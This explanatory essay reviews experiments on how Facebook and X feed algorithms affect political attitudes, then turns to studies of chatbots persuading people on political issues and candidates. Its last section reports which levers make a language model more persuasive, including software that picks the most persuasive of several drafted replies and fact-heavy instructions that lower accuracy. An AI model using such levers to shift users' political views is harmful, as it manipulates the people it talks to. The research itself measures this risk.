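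These experiments estimate the effect of changing one person's ranking while everyone else on the platform keeps the usual one. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that ranking can also affect what people choose to write. If angry posts do well under the usual ranking, people have a reason to write more of them, and those posts also appear in chronological feeds. An experiment on individuals cannot remove this interference.

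**No reshared posts.** Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues also showed some Facebook users a feed without posts reshared by friends, Pages or groups. Time on Facebook fell by only about 5 percent. The share of political content fell by nearly 20 percent, political news by more than half, and content from untrustworthy sources by 31 percent. The change also reduced participants' knowledge of the news. Guess's explanation is that most political news in Facebook feeds arrives through reshares, and more of it comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

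Affective polarization did not fall. Eckles reports an interval of −0.005 to +0.030 standard deviations in the unweighted results, so among participants, removing reshares could have raised partisan hostility a little but is unlikely to have lowered it by more than a trivial amount. This is fairly good evidence that taking viral posts out of one person's feed would not quickly make that person less hostile to the other party. The experiment again changed only the participant's own feed, and the participant's friends could still see the viral posts and repeat what they had read.

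**Fewer posts from like-minded sources.** In the experiment most directly about echo chambers, Nyhan and colleagues moved posts from like-minded friends, Pages and groups down the feeds of randomly chosen users from 24 September to 23 December. The final sample, including the control group, was 23,377 people. The share of posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 36.2 percent, or from about 143 posts a day to 92. Posts from sources with no clear leaning made up most of the difference, rising from 25.6 to 35.9 percent, while posts from sources on the other side rose from 20.7 to 27.9 percent. People in the treatment group also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they did see.

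The researchers measured eight main attitudes after the election, while the feeds were still altered. Seven of the eight estimates, including the one for affective polarization, were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.1 or more on these seven attitudes. The eighth estimate, for how consistently people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056, with bounds from 0.001 to 0.111, so it is weaker evidence of no effect than the others. None of 272 preregistered subgroup estimates was significant after correction for multiple tests.

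The counterfactual here is one person's Facebook feed with about a third fewer like-minded posts and other media unchanged. If participants had replaced those posts with partisan news from elsewhere, this could have hidden an effect. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out a change of more than 0.07 standard deviations in self-reported use of like-minded outlets outside Facebook. For ethical reasons, they reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and they acknowledge that an increase might have had a larger effect.

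### Six weeks without the platform

Removing one feature shows little about the effect of access to the whole platform. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, tested the effect of access with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom had been using the platform for more than 15 minutes a day. They offered 27 percent of the participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before election day, and the rest $25 to stay off for the first week only. Both groups started with a week away so that neither would be more likely to drop out or to guess what answers the researchers wanted. The results therefore reflect the five weeks in which only one group was away.

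Some people in the deactivation group logged in anyway. About 90 percent of participants used the platform on a given day before the experiment, and this fell to between 15 and 20 percent in the deactivation group, a reduction of roughly 83 percent. To estimate the effect of staying away completely, Allcott and colleagues divided the difference between the groups by the reduction in use. A difference of 0.025 standard deviations, for example, would become 0.025 ÷ 0.83, or 0.030. This method is valid only if the offer affected people's politics solely through their use of the platform. The estimate also applies only to people who would leave for $150, who may not resemble other users. Of 10.6 million people invited to the Facebook experiment, 52,821 agreed to take part and were willing to deactivate.

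In the counterfactual, people went without one platform but could still use all other media, including WhatsApp and Messenger. This condition is close to a usual-media baseline, and the measured effect includes what people did with the freed time. Among participants who let the researchers track their app use, the control group spent about 43 minutes a day on the Facebook app. People who left Facebook spent about 2 more minutes a day on Instagram, 8 more on other social apps and 1 more on news apps, which together replaced roughly a quarter of their Facebook time. Leaving Instagram freed about 16 minutes a day, and other social apps took up about half of that.

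Displacement of political information was smaller still. Without Facebook or Instagram, people did not report turning to newspapers or television instead. They reported getting political information about 25 times a week rather than 26, and getting less of it from online news and television news. One explanation is that people had been seeing those outlets' stories on Facebook and did not look for them elsewhere. A chatbot that summarises news articles could also expose people to reporting they would not otherwise look for, in which case an analyst who assumed that it only replaced news outlets would get the displacement wrong.

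The results for the main outcomes are below, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. A negative number means the outcome was lower among people who left the platform.

| Outcome | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political participation (SD) | −0.167 | −0.090 |
| Political knowledge (SD) | −0.033 (−0.069 to 0.003) | near zero (−0.028 to 0.050) |
| Affective polarization (SD) | −0.031 (−0.062 to 0.000) | −0.030 (−0.064 to 0.003) |
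| Issue polarization (SD) | interval within ±0.04 | interval within ±0.04 |
| Perceived legitimacy of the election (SD) | interval within ±0.04 | interval within ±0.04 |
| Turnout (percentage points) | interval within about ±1.6 | interval within about ±1.6 |

SD = standard deviations.

The clearest effect was a fall in political participation, mainly because people posted about politics and signed petitions online less often. Part of that fall was automatic, since people cannot post on a platform they have left.

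Facebook's small effect on knowledge combines two opposite changes. People who left Facebook were 0.098 standard deviations worse at telling real recent events from invented ones. For example, they were less likely to know that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. But they may also have become 0.042 standard deviations better at rejecting misinformation, though this result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. They were less likely to believe that millions of people had cast fraudulent ballots. For comparison, college graduates scored more than half a standard deviation higher than other participants on both measures. If both effects are real, Facebook was informing and misinforming the same population, and a single knowledge score would hide most of the harm and benefit.

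The near-zero average for issue polarization may also combine opposite effects in the two parties. Leaving Facebook increased issue polarization among strong Democrats and seems to have reduced it among strong Republicans, although that result was not significant. Allcott and colleagues suggest that both groups may have moved toward Democratic positions. Such a shift would move Democrats further from the middle and Republicans closer to it, so the two effects would roughly cancel in the average.

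Earlier deactivation experiments had found somewhat larger effects. Before the 2018 midterm elections, Allcott, Gentzkow and two colleagues randomized 2,897 people and found that leaving Facebook reduced issue polarization by 0.10 standard deviations and news knowledge by about as much as in 2020. Affective polarization fell by an estimated 0.06 standard deviations, which was not significant. Other experiments were smaller, and one included only 167 students at Texas A&M University. In the two that preceded *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* (2024), the comparison group kept using Facebook as normal instead of taking a week off. The 2020 experiment confirmed the loss of news knowledge but not the fall in issue polarization. Allcott and colleagues suggest this could be because a presidential campaign already surrounds people with politics, or because they asked about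 different issues in 2020.

### The possible effect on votes for Trump

Allcott and colleagues scored each participant's reported vote as 1 for Donald Trump, −1 for Joe Biden and 0 for anything else, including not voting. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026, with an interval from −0.046 to −0.005. Since the average covers everyone in the sample, this is equivalent to about 13 in every 1,000 participants switching from Trump to Biden, or 26 in every 1,000 staying home instead of voting for Trump. The paper expresses these figures as percentages of Trump voters, which would imply a smaller effect. Leaving Facebook lowered Trump's share of the two-party vote in the sample by 1.16 percentage points. Leaving Instagram had no significant effect.

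The interval excludes zero, but the result missed the significance threshold that the researchers had preregistered. They set a stricter threshold because they were running 16 tests, one for each of eight main outcomes on each of two platforms. Even if a treatment has no effect, about one test in 20 will look significant at the usual 5 percent level. The researchers therefore converted each P value, the probability of an estimate at least that far from zero if there were no effect, into a Q value, which accounts for the other tests. Accepting only results with a Q value below 0.05 should keep the expected share of false findings among them to about 5 percent. The Trump result had a P value of 0.015 but a Q value of 0.076.

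There are still reasons to take the result seriously. About a fifth of the control group reported voting differently from how they had planned at the start, so there was room for votes to change. Several related estimates, including those for views of Trump and turnout by party, pointed in the same direction. The result also held in a worst-case test for differences in who dropped out.

But participants' opinion of Trump hardly changed. Given the relationship between favourability and voting in the control group, the small fall in favourability would predict a drop of only about 0.008 in the vote score, less than a third of the estimate. The votes were also self-reported, and the sample differed from the electorate. The result is best treated as a possible effect that needs replication, not as another null result, because Allcott and colleagues consider an effect of this size meaningful in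 a close election. If real, it would also mean that the platform changed votes without detectably widening the gap between the parties.

### Large changes in exposure, small changes in attitudes

All four experiments changed people's media use far more than their political attitudes. A different ranking cut time on Facebook by a fifth, removing reshares halved the political news people saw, and paying people to leave eliminated most of their use. People knew less about the news in some of these cases, and those who left participated less in politics online. The experiments changed average affective polarization by no more than about 0.03 standard deviations.

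Whether 0.03 is negligible depends on how long the effect takes to build up. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarization in the United States has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. If the estimate of 0.031 for leaving Facebook were exactly right, five weeks away would undo about a year and a half of that growth. The researchers call the effect small relative to the long-term trend, which is true of the trend as a whole. They also say that any contribution from Facebook must be either small or slow to accumulate, but their experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

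The researchers offer several reasons why attitudes moved so little. Nyhan and colleagues note that political posts are a small part of Facebook and that Facebook is a small part of what most people read and watch, so even a big change to the feed may barely change what people see overall. Persuasion is also hard in general, and perhaps harder during a bitter presidential campaign. When the first papers came out, Stroud and Tucker added that three months may have been too short, or that the platforms had already been around too long for a change to matter. They said they did not know which explanation was right.

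## Why the null results are disputed, and what experiments on X added

Some critics argue that the experiments found little change in attitudes because they could not have detected much more. Meta altered the usual feed partway through, the participants had already used the platforms for years, and nearly everyone they knew kept the usual feed. Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, run without the platform's help, both found political effects.

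### Meta's emergency changes

The experiment on chronological feeds ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and its control group kept Facebook's ordinary ranking. But that ranking changed partway through. According to University College Dublin, around the start of November Meta began making 63 temporary "break glass" changes meant to make untrustworthy news less visible around the election.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how much difference the changes made. They used a separate Meta dataset that counts how often users viewed links to news articles, and sorted more than a thousand news sources by ratings for factual reporting. After the election, the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent. Trustworthy sources kept their relative gain until early March 2021.

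The original paper, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), used a very similar measure and reported 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content in Facebook's algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. This is the same difference as the 69 percent rise from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one. Munger, who writes the newsletter *Never Met a Science*, took this to mean that the algorithm "actively results in less political content and less zero-credibility clickbait". Bagchi and colleagues objected that readers would credit Facebook's normal ranking with an improvement that came partly from temporary measures.

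Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about what it did during the study, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta and its research partners also said that the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in the paper that results might differ "if a different content ranking system were used" as the alternative to Facebook's own. But that caveat is about other possible treatments, while the complaint is that the control, Facebook's own ranking, changed. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* adds that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency changes. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of Science, wanted readers to know of the concerns before another election, though he saw no need for a correction at that point. The journal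 published a correction to the paper, Guess (2024), that December.

The chronological feed probably did increase exposure to untrustworthy sources, but by less than the reported 69 percent. These sources made up about 2.6 percent of posts in the ordinary feed and about 4.4 percent in the chronological one. If the emergency changes had cut the ordinary feed's share by 24 percent throughout the experiment, the share would have been about 3.4 percent without them, still below 4.4 percent. This correction is probably too large, because the changes seem to have overlapped with only about seven of the experiment's 13 weeks. To account for the whole gap, they would have had to cut the share by more than 70 percent during those weeks.

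The 24 percent figure is rough because it comes from comparing views before and after the election without a control group, and many other things changed that week. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a surge in false stories after the vote could have hidden part of the true reduction. They also rated news outlets, whereas Guess and colleagues counted any post from users whom Facebook had flagged at least twice.

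The null result on attitudes still holds for the feed people had in late 2020, but it is weaker evidence about Facebook's normal ranking. Attitudes did not diverge even though the emergency changes widened the gap in untrustworthy content between the two groups, so the smaller gap under normal ranking probably would not have changed attitudes either. But the emergency changes may also have removed inflammatory posts from the control group's feed, which would have made the two groups' feeds more alike and could have hidden a polarizing effect of the normal algorithm.

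The same doubt applies to the experiments on reshares and like-minded sources, which ran over the same months and appear to have used the same control group. Nyhan and colleagues can partly answer this doubt for the like-minded sources experiment, because they recorded what each group saw every day. The control group's share of posts from like-minded sources stayed close to 53.7 percent throughout, so the emergency changes did not visibly affect it. The deactivation experiment is the least affected, since people stayed off their accounts before election day and most of the changes seem to have come around or after it. Nobody outside Meta can be sure of this, because the company has not published the exact timing of most of the changes.

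Even the effect of normal ranking is disputed. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues concluded that it made audiences for political news more segregated. Messing (2023), in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, replied that ranking increased segregation when they grouped links by website, but barely changed it when they looked at individual links. González-Bailón and Lazer answered that ranking increased segregation for links from users and Pages and reduced it for links from groups, so the overall figure combined two opposite effects. Both sides agree that Facebook's recommendations of friends, Pages and groups may have divided people's networks, and a few months with a different ranking would leave those networks in place.

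### A short change after years of use

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, consider hysteresis a basic problem with any study that takes something away. Hysteresis means that the state of a system depends on its history, so removing a cause need not undo its effect. Suppose researchers ask long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. The users will still speak the language afterwards, but that wouldn't mean Duolingo had taught them nothing. In the same way, someone who grew hostile to the other party over ten years on Facebook could easily stay hostile through three months with a different feed.

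A short withdrawal study can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Smokers who give up for two weeks tend to become irritable and gain weight, and researchers who ended their study then would conclude that cigarettes calm people down and keep them slim. Bak-Coleman and colleagues find the possible fall in votes for Trump among people who left Facebook all the more striking because most voters had formed their opinion of the sitting president years earlier. Even a large effect of Facebook on that opinion might not have reversed at all in six weeks.

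Nyhan and colleagues had raised the same limitation. They wrote that their design could not capture the effects of earlier Facebook use or effects that build up over years, and they recommended longer experiments and experiments with new users. They also checked whether the treatment's effect depended on how long people had been on Facebook, and found no sign that it did. This is weak evidence against hysteresis, since people with a shorter history should have had less to undo. But few American adults were new to the platform by 2020.

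These analogies show that a large effect could have produced the null results, but they are not evidence that it did. We know Duolingo teaches people something because we can test them before and after they start using it, but hardly anyone tested Facebook's users that way when they joined.

### Effects that reach other people

Interference is hard to avoid on a social network, because users write and share the posts that other users read. A participant with a chronological feed still saw posts that friends had found through the algorithm and shared. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to testing whether surges in demand cause blackouts by overloading some of the substations in a power grid and using others as a control group. The two groups look the same whether few or many substations are overloaded, because the rest of the grid compensates for a few, and overloading many causes a blackout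 everywhere.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an algorithm makes everyone on a platform more hostile by 0.10 standard deviations. The ranking of each person's own feed accounts for 0.02 of this, and the angrier things that other people write and say account for the other 0.08. An experiment that changes the ranking for only a small share of users will find an effect of 0.02, even if it has many participants and is run carefully.

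Most of that example is speculative, but some evidence supports the mechanism. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking what spreads, which gradually changes the information available to everyone. A study cited by Bak-Coleman and colleagues measured a 23 percent increase in incivility among US politicians on Twitter and attributed part of it to the positive feedback their uncivil tweets received.

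To include effects on other people, researchers would have to assign whole circles of friends and relatives to the same condition, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no experiment that has done this. Studies that compare places where internet access or social media arrived earlier or later include these effects. They have more consistently found harm, such as more hate crimes, lower trust and more support for populists. However, they assume that earlier access changed politics only through the internet or social media, and places that got access early were often already different.

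### Averages that hide heavily exposed minorities

The people most likely to be harmed may also be too few to affect an average. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of who sees false and extremist content, and found that most people saw very little of either. Around the 2016 election, 1 percent of Twitter users accounted for 80 percent of exposures to links from dubious websites. In the second half of 2020, 6.3 percent of YouTube users accounted for about 80 percent of exposure to extremist channels.

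If a feed moved the most exposed 1 percent of its users by half a standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be 0.005 standard deviations, about a quarter of the smallest effect on affective polarization that Nyhan and colleagues could expect to detect. Their sample of 23,377 would include roughly 234 of these users, or 117 in each group. An analysis of those users alone would have a margin of error of about 0.26 standard deviations, so it could detect an effect of 0.5 but would probably miss one of 0.2. These users would also have had to volunteer for a study by Facebook and academics, and only a small percentage of the people invited did.

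Even so, Budak and colleagues think people who see a lot of extremist material mostly go looking for it, and they do not conclude that algorithms are doing great undetected damage. Regular viewers of extremist YouTube channels tended to have high levels of racial resentment and hostile sexism already, and only 0.4 percent of YouTube's recommendations led to such channels. After Parler, a social network popular with the far right, went offline in January 2021, its users' overall consumption of fringe content did not detectably fall, because they moved to similar sites. This is another example of displacement, and it implies that a source can expose people to a lot of harmful material while adding little harm.

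The people in the Parler result were already interested in fringe content by 2021, so it does not show that they would have become interested without social media. Budak and colleagues recommend measuring exposure at the extremes of the distribution as well as the average, and running experiments with heavy consumers. Both recommendations seem right regardless of one's position on the algorithms.

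### What the null results still show

Bak-Coleman and colleagues call these problems "fundamental barriers to meaningful causal inference". This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the 2020 experiments to say what social media has done to American society. Budak and colleagues, who are far more sceptical about the harms, also think that question is probably unanswerable, as it is for television. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues go too far if they mean that we learned nothing from the experiments.

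The experiments that found null results gave precise answers to a narrower question. If viral posts or like-minded sources were keeping people hostile, three months with fewer of them should have reduced affective polarization. Many critics of social media had expected something like that.

The results are also useful to anyone considering a remedy, such as a legislator who wants to require chronological feeds. They suggest that the change would not make existing Facebook users noticeably less partisan in the first few months. If the reason is hysteresis, meaning that an effect persists after its cause is removed, the algorithm may have caused the polarization even though removing it would do little to reverse it. A rule for the whole platform could have a larger effect than the experiments found, because it would also change what people post.

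Each result applies to a particular platform and period, and Meta decided what outsiders could learn about its platforms. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* points out that researchers relied on Meta's classifiers to label users and content, which makes the findings hard for others to replicate. Academics preregister their analyses, but platforms do not have to register changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knew it was being studied could improve its feed during the study. They do not show that Meta did this, and Meta had an obvious reason to act against false claims of voter fraud that November. But a company without such a reason could also improve its feed during a study, and researchers might never find out.

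### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran an experiment on X without the platform's permission (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow and an algorithmic feed, which reorders those posts and adds others from accounts they don't follow. The researchers randomly assigned people who used X at least several times a month to one of the two feeds and paid them, through the polling company YouGov, to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

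About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest had been using the chronological one. Random assignment therefore produced two experiments. The first compared people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one with people who stayed on the chronological feed (1,206 in total). The second compared people who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one with people who stayed on the algorithmic feed (3,759 in total).

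| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative views on policy and current news (SD) | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Shares Republican priorities (percentage points) | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (percentage points) | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| No positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky (percentage points) | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization (SD) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

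SD = standard deviations.

Switching the algorithm on made people's views more conservative on all of these topics. The effect on the overall index was 0.12, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Switching it off had no significant effect on any of them, even though the second experiment had about three times as many participants as the first. The P value for the overall index in that experiment implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06. If switching the algorithm off had reversed the effect of switching it on, the estimate should have been around −0.12.

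Gauthier and colleagues asked some participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds, one chronological and one algorithmic. Conservative posts made up 14.6 percent of the chronological feed and 17.1 percent of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts was nearly the same, at 32 and 33 percent. The algorithmic feed had fewer posts from news organisations (11.3 percent, compared with 26.7 percent in the chronological feed) and more from political activists (27.3 percent, compared with 21.5 percent).

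Participants who switched the algorithm on also became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal ones. Once someone follows an account, its posts appear in the chronological feed too. After seven weeks with the algorithm, these participants' chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Participants who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed, so they continued to see many of the people it had introduced them to.

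New follows probably explain only part of the asymmetry. The share of people following any conservative account rose from 8.0 to 11.7 percent. If only those extra 3.7 percent had changed their views, each would have had to move by an implausible amount, more than three standard deviations, to produce the average shift. Some people who already followed such accounts will have added more, and many others presumably changed their views because of posts the algorithm showed them. If switching the algorithm off had no effect on that last group, their new opinions must have lasted after the posts stopped, as hysteresis would predict.

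The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation, because they did not assign people's original feeds. Those who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the two groups to match on such characteristics, but people who turn off an algorithm may also differ in ways the surveys did not record, such as how much they like to be in control. Since the algorithmic feed was the default, many of these people had probably used it before, so even this experiment was not a test on people who had never encountered it.

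The results come from one platform in one summer, a year before its owner, Elon Musk, endorsed Trump. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. Gauthier and colleagues classified posts by political leaning and type of account but didn't check whether the posts were accurate. The experiment is good evidence that X's algorithm changed opinions. But a shift toward conservative views isn't a harm in itself, and nobody has shown how much of the shift came from misleading posts.

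The 2020 Facebook experiments tested only the effect of switching the algorithmic feed off, and they found no shift in users' politics. Switching the algorithmic feed off on X also had no effect, but switching it on did. The Facebook null result is therefore poor evidence that the algorithm had not already shifted users' politics, although the X results don't prove that it had.

### Ranking hostile posts up or down

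X's algorithm did not detectably change affective polarization in either direction, but reordering the feed in a different way did. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a browser extension that reorders a person's X feed as it loads. A language model scored each political post on eight criteria, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that met at least four counted as hostile.

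In the summer of 2024, researchers ran two ten-day experiments with a total of 1,256 people, each with its own control group. They left all the feeds alone for the first three days. For the next seven, they moved hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment and inserted extra ones in the other. People who saw fewer hostile posts felt warmer toward the opposing party by 2.11 points on a 100-point scale (interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more felt colder by 2.48 points (interval 0.17 to 4.79).

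Each interval only just excludes zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence, but the two separate experiments are more convincing together because opposite treatments had opposite effects. About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

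Piccardi and colleagues probably found an effect where the Facebook experiments did not because they changed much more of the relevant content. Hostile posts made up about 10.6 percent of what their participants saw before the treatment, and the extension cut exposure to them by 91 percent, demoting 22 posts a day for the median person. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded sources on Facebook, uncivil content fell only from 3.15 to 2.81 percent of the feed, or by a little over one post a day. The studies' definitions of hostile and uncivil content differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Like-minded sources also post recipes and holiday photos, and removing those is unlikely to change how people feel about the other party.

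The participants were also easier to affect than average. All identified as Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5 percent of the content in their feeds had to be political, which excluded about a quarter of the people screened. If the excluded quarter would not have reacted at all, the average effect of reducing hostile posts among everyone screened would be about 1.5 points. The final survey came the day after the treatment ended, while the Facebook researchers asked about attitudes over several weeks. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*, notes that nobody knows whether the effect lasts. The effects on anger and sadness seem not to have lasted, since they appeared in short surveys inside the feed but not in the final survey.

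The researchers equate the effects they measured to about three years of growth in American affective polarization. The comparison gives a sense of scale but is not a sound basis for extrapolation, because a change that appears within one week may fade the next.

Unlike the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, this one produced roughly equal effects in both directions. That doesn't contradict the asymmetry they found. Piccardi and colleagues asked how people felt about the other party after a week of seeing more or fewer hostile posts, and that feeling could shift quickly either way. Views on Ukraine or immigration picked up from accounts people chose to follow may be harder to reverse. The extension demoted an average of 85 hostile posts a day in one experiment and added only 11 in the other, yet feelings moved about as far. Adding hostile posts might therefore have a larger effect per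 post than demoting them, but the intervals are too wide to tell.

The experiments on X also address different questions about affective polarization. Piccardi and colleagues showed that changing the ranking of hostile posts can affect it. Gauthier and colleagues tested X's actual algorithm, which changed many kinds of content at once and promoted a lot of entertainment. Similarly, an experiment with a chatbot told to stir up hostility would address a different question from one with an ordinary assistant.

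Browser extensions have made this kind of research possible on other platforms. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used one to assign 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit to a control group or one of five alternative rankings. These extensions work only in desktop browsers, so they miss what people see on their phones. They also can't show what would happen if everyone's feed changed.

### Removal, introduction and the record of the control

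The baseline can include a person's past use of a source. Let Y(a, b) be a person's outcome, where a is 1 if they used the source in the past and b is 1 if they use it now. An experiment that introduces the source to people who have never used it estimates Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0). An experiment that takes it away from existing users estimates Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0). These two effects are equal only under special conditions, such as when the source affects everyone equally and its effect disappears as soon as people stop using it.

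Suppose a feed has moved its users from 50 to 56 on an opinion scale, and they drift back only to 55 in the month after they leave it. A removal experiment will find an effect of 1 point, although the feed's full effect is 6 points. Both figures are correct. The 1-point figure is useful for deciding whether to ban the feed, because it shows how much a ban would change existing users' opinions, at least at first. The 6-point figure shows how much the feed has contributed to those opinions.

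Marginal persuasive harm is measured against what would have happened without the source, which for a long-time user means never having used it. An experiment that takes the source away from current users can therefore badly understate the harm. This already matters for chatbots, because many people have used them for years. Paying those people to stop for a month would measure only the part of the effect that wears off within that month.

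The baseline also changes when a platform changes its algorithm. In 2026, a study of 715 American users found that X's algorithm favoured posts that conflicted with their values. Petrova (2026), in *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, reports that this happened because users tended to argue with posts they disliked. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that X changed the algorithm after the results came out and cut such recommendations by a factor of about ten, as quoted by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *斯坦福大学研究* (2026). If Bier is right, a team that repeated the study today would be comparing the chronological feed with a different algorithm from the one originally tested.

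Events can change the comparison even if the algorithm stays the same. In simulations from *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed usually reduced engagement but increased it in about a third of months. Tucker and Allen warn in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) that later changes to a platform may invalidate earlier findings.

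Researchers can't stop a company from updating its product during an experiment, but they can record what the control group received. Gauthier and colleagues saved posts from both feeds before and after their seven-week experiment, so others can check what the algorithm was showing people in 2023. Two snapshots would miss a temporary change between them, but daily records would reveal it. Nyhan and colleagues used daily records to notice that a technical fault had weakened their treatment on 2 and 3 November 2020, the day before the US election and election day itself.

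## Chatbots against a placebo or a written message

Control groups are easier to set up in chatbot experiments than in studies of Facebook or X, because the researchers decide exactly what the control group receives. But they have chosen different controls, so 10-point effects in two experiments can mean quite different things.

### The standard experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments of this kind, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant went through the same steps:

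1. She rated her agreement with statements about one political issue, on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained her view in writing.
2. A program assigned her at random to the treatment group or the control group.
3. In the treatment group, she discussed the issue with a model that had instructions to win her over to a particular position. In the control group, she had no persuasive conversation.
4. She rated the same statements again.

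The effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings, adjusted for the first ratings. The adjustment makes the estimate more precise because someone who starts at 80 usually ends near 80, whichever group they are in.

Participants were paid if they completed two exchanges with the model, but they averaged seven, which took about nine minutes. Between 2 and 4 percent dropped out after assignment, and the rate differed slightly between conditions. The main results stayed the same when Hackenburg and colleagues assumed that no dropout had changed their mind.

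Across all conditions, a conversation moved people an average of 9.4 points toward the model's position. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, and the August 2024 version moved them 8.6. One month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. The effect that Chen and colleagues found on views of college tuition faded to a similar extent.

Other researchers give the control group a chatbot too, and the result depends partly on its instructions. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) had 811 Americans discuss US support for Ukraine with GPT-4o. In the treatment group, the chatbot argued for keeping support at its current level, which was the middle of a seven-point scale. Walter told the control group's chatbot to make people feel "validated in their opinions". Walter wanted both groups to think equally hard about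 the topic, so that any difference would come from the persuasion.

The treatment reduced polarization by about 20 percentage points. But some of that difference may come from the control chatbot, because validating people's views could push them further from the middle. A control conversation about recycling would avoid this problem, but then only the treatment group would have spent several minutes thinking about Ukraine.

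### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared models, training methods and instructions to measure how much each adds to the effect. Brackets show 95 percent intervals where the paper gives them.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | +1.6 (1.1 to 2.1) |
| Software that picks the most persuasive reply, on open models | +2.3 |
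| The same software, on commercial models | +0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | +2.3 (1.8 to 2.8) |
| Personal information about the participant | +0.4 (0.2 to 0.6) |

Later training can matter as much as model size. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size and differ mainly in their later training, yet their effects differ by about 3 points. That is roughly the gain the researchers predict from a hundred times more computing power.

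The software that picks replies was a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would shift opinion most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A local pressure group would therefore not need one of the leading models to build a misleading voter guide.

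The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. Two techniques that human campaigners use, fitting the argument to the listener's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, but the changes that increased the number of claims also tended to make the claims less accurate.

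The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who initially disagreed with the model's position. The second number is less alarming than it looks, because people who disagree have more room to move and even the average chatbot in the study shifted them by 15.2 points.

### Elections in three countries

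Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments on support for political candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). Each participant chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them and wrote about it. They then had three rounds of conversation with a chatbot that received their answers, could search the web, and argued for one of the two candidates. The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, where they also told some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence.

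| Election | People | Gap in candidate preference, in points | 95% interval | Gap without facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 | not tested |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 | 4.2 |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 | 2.2 |

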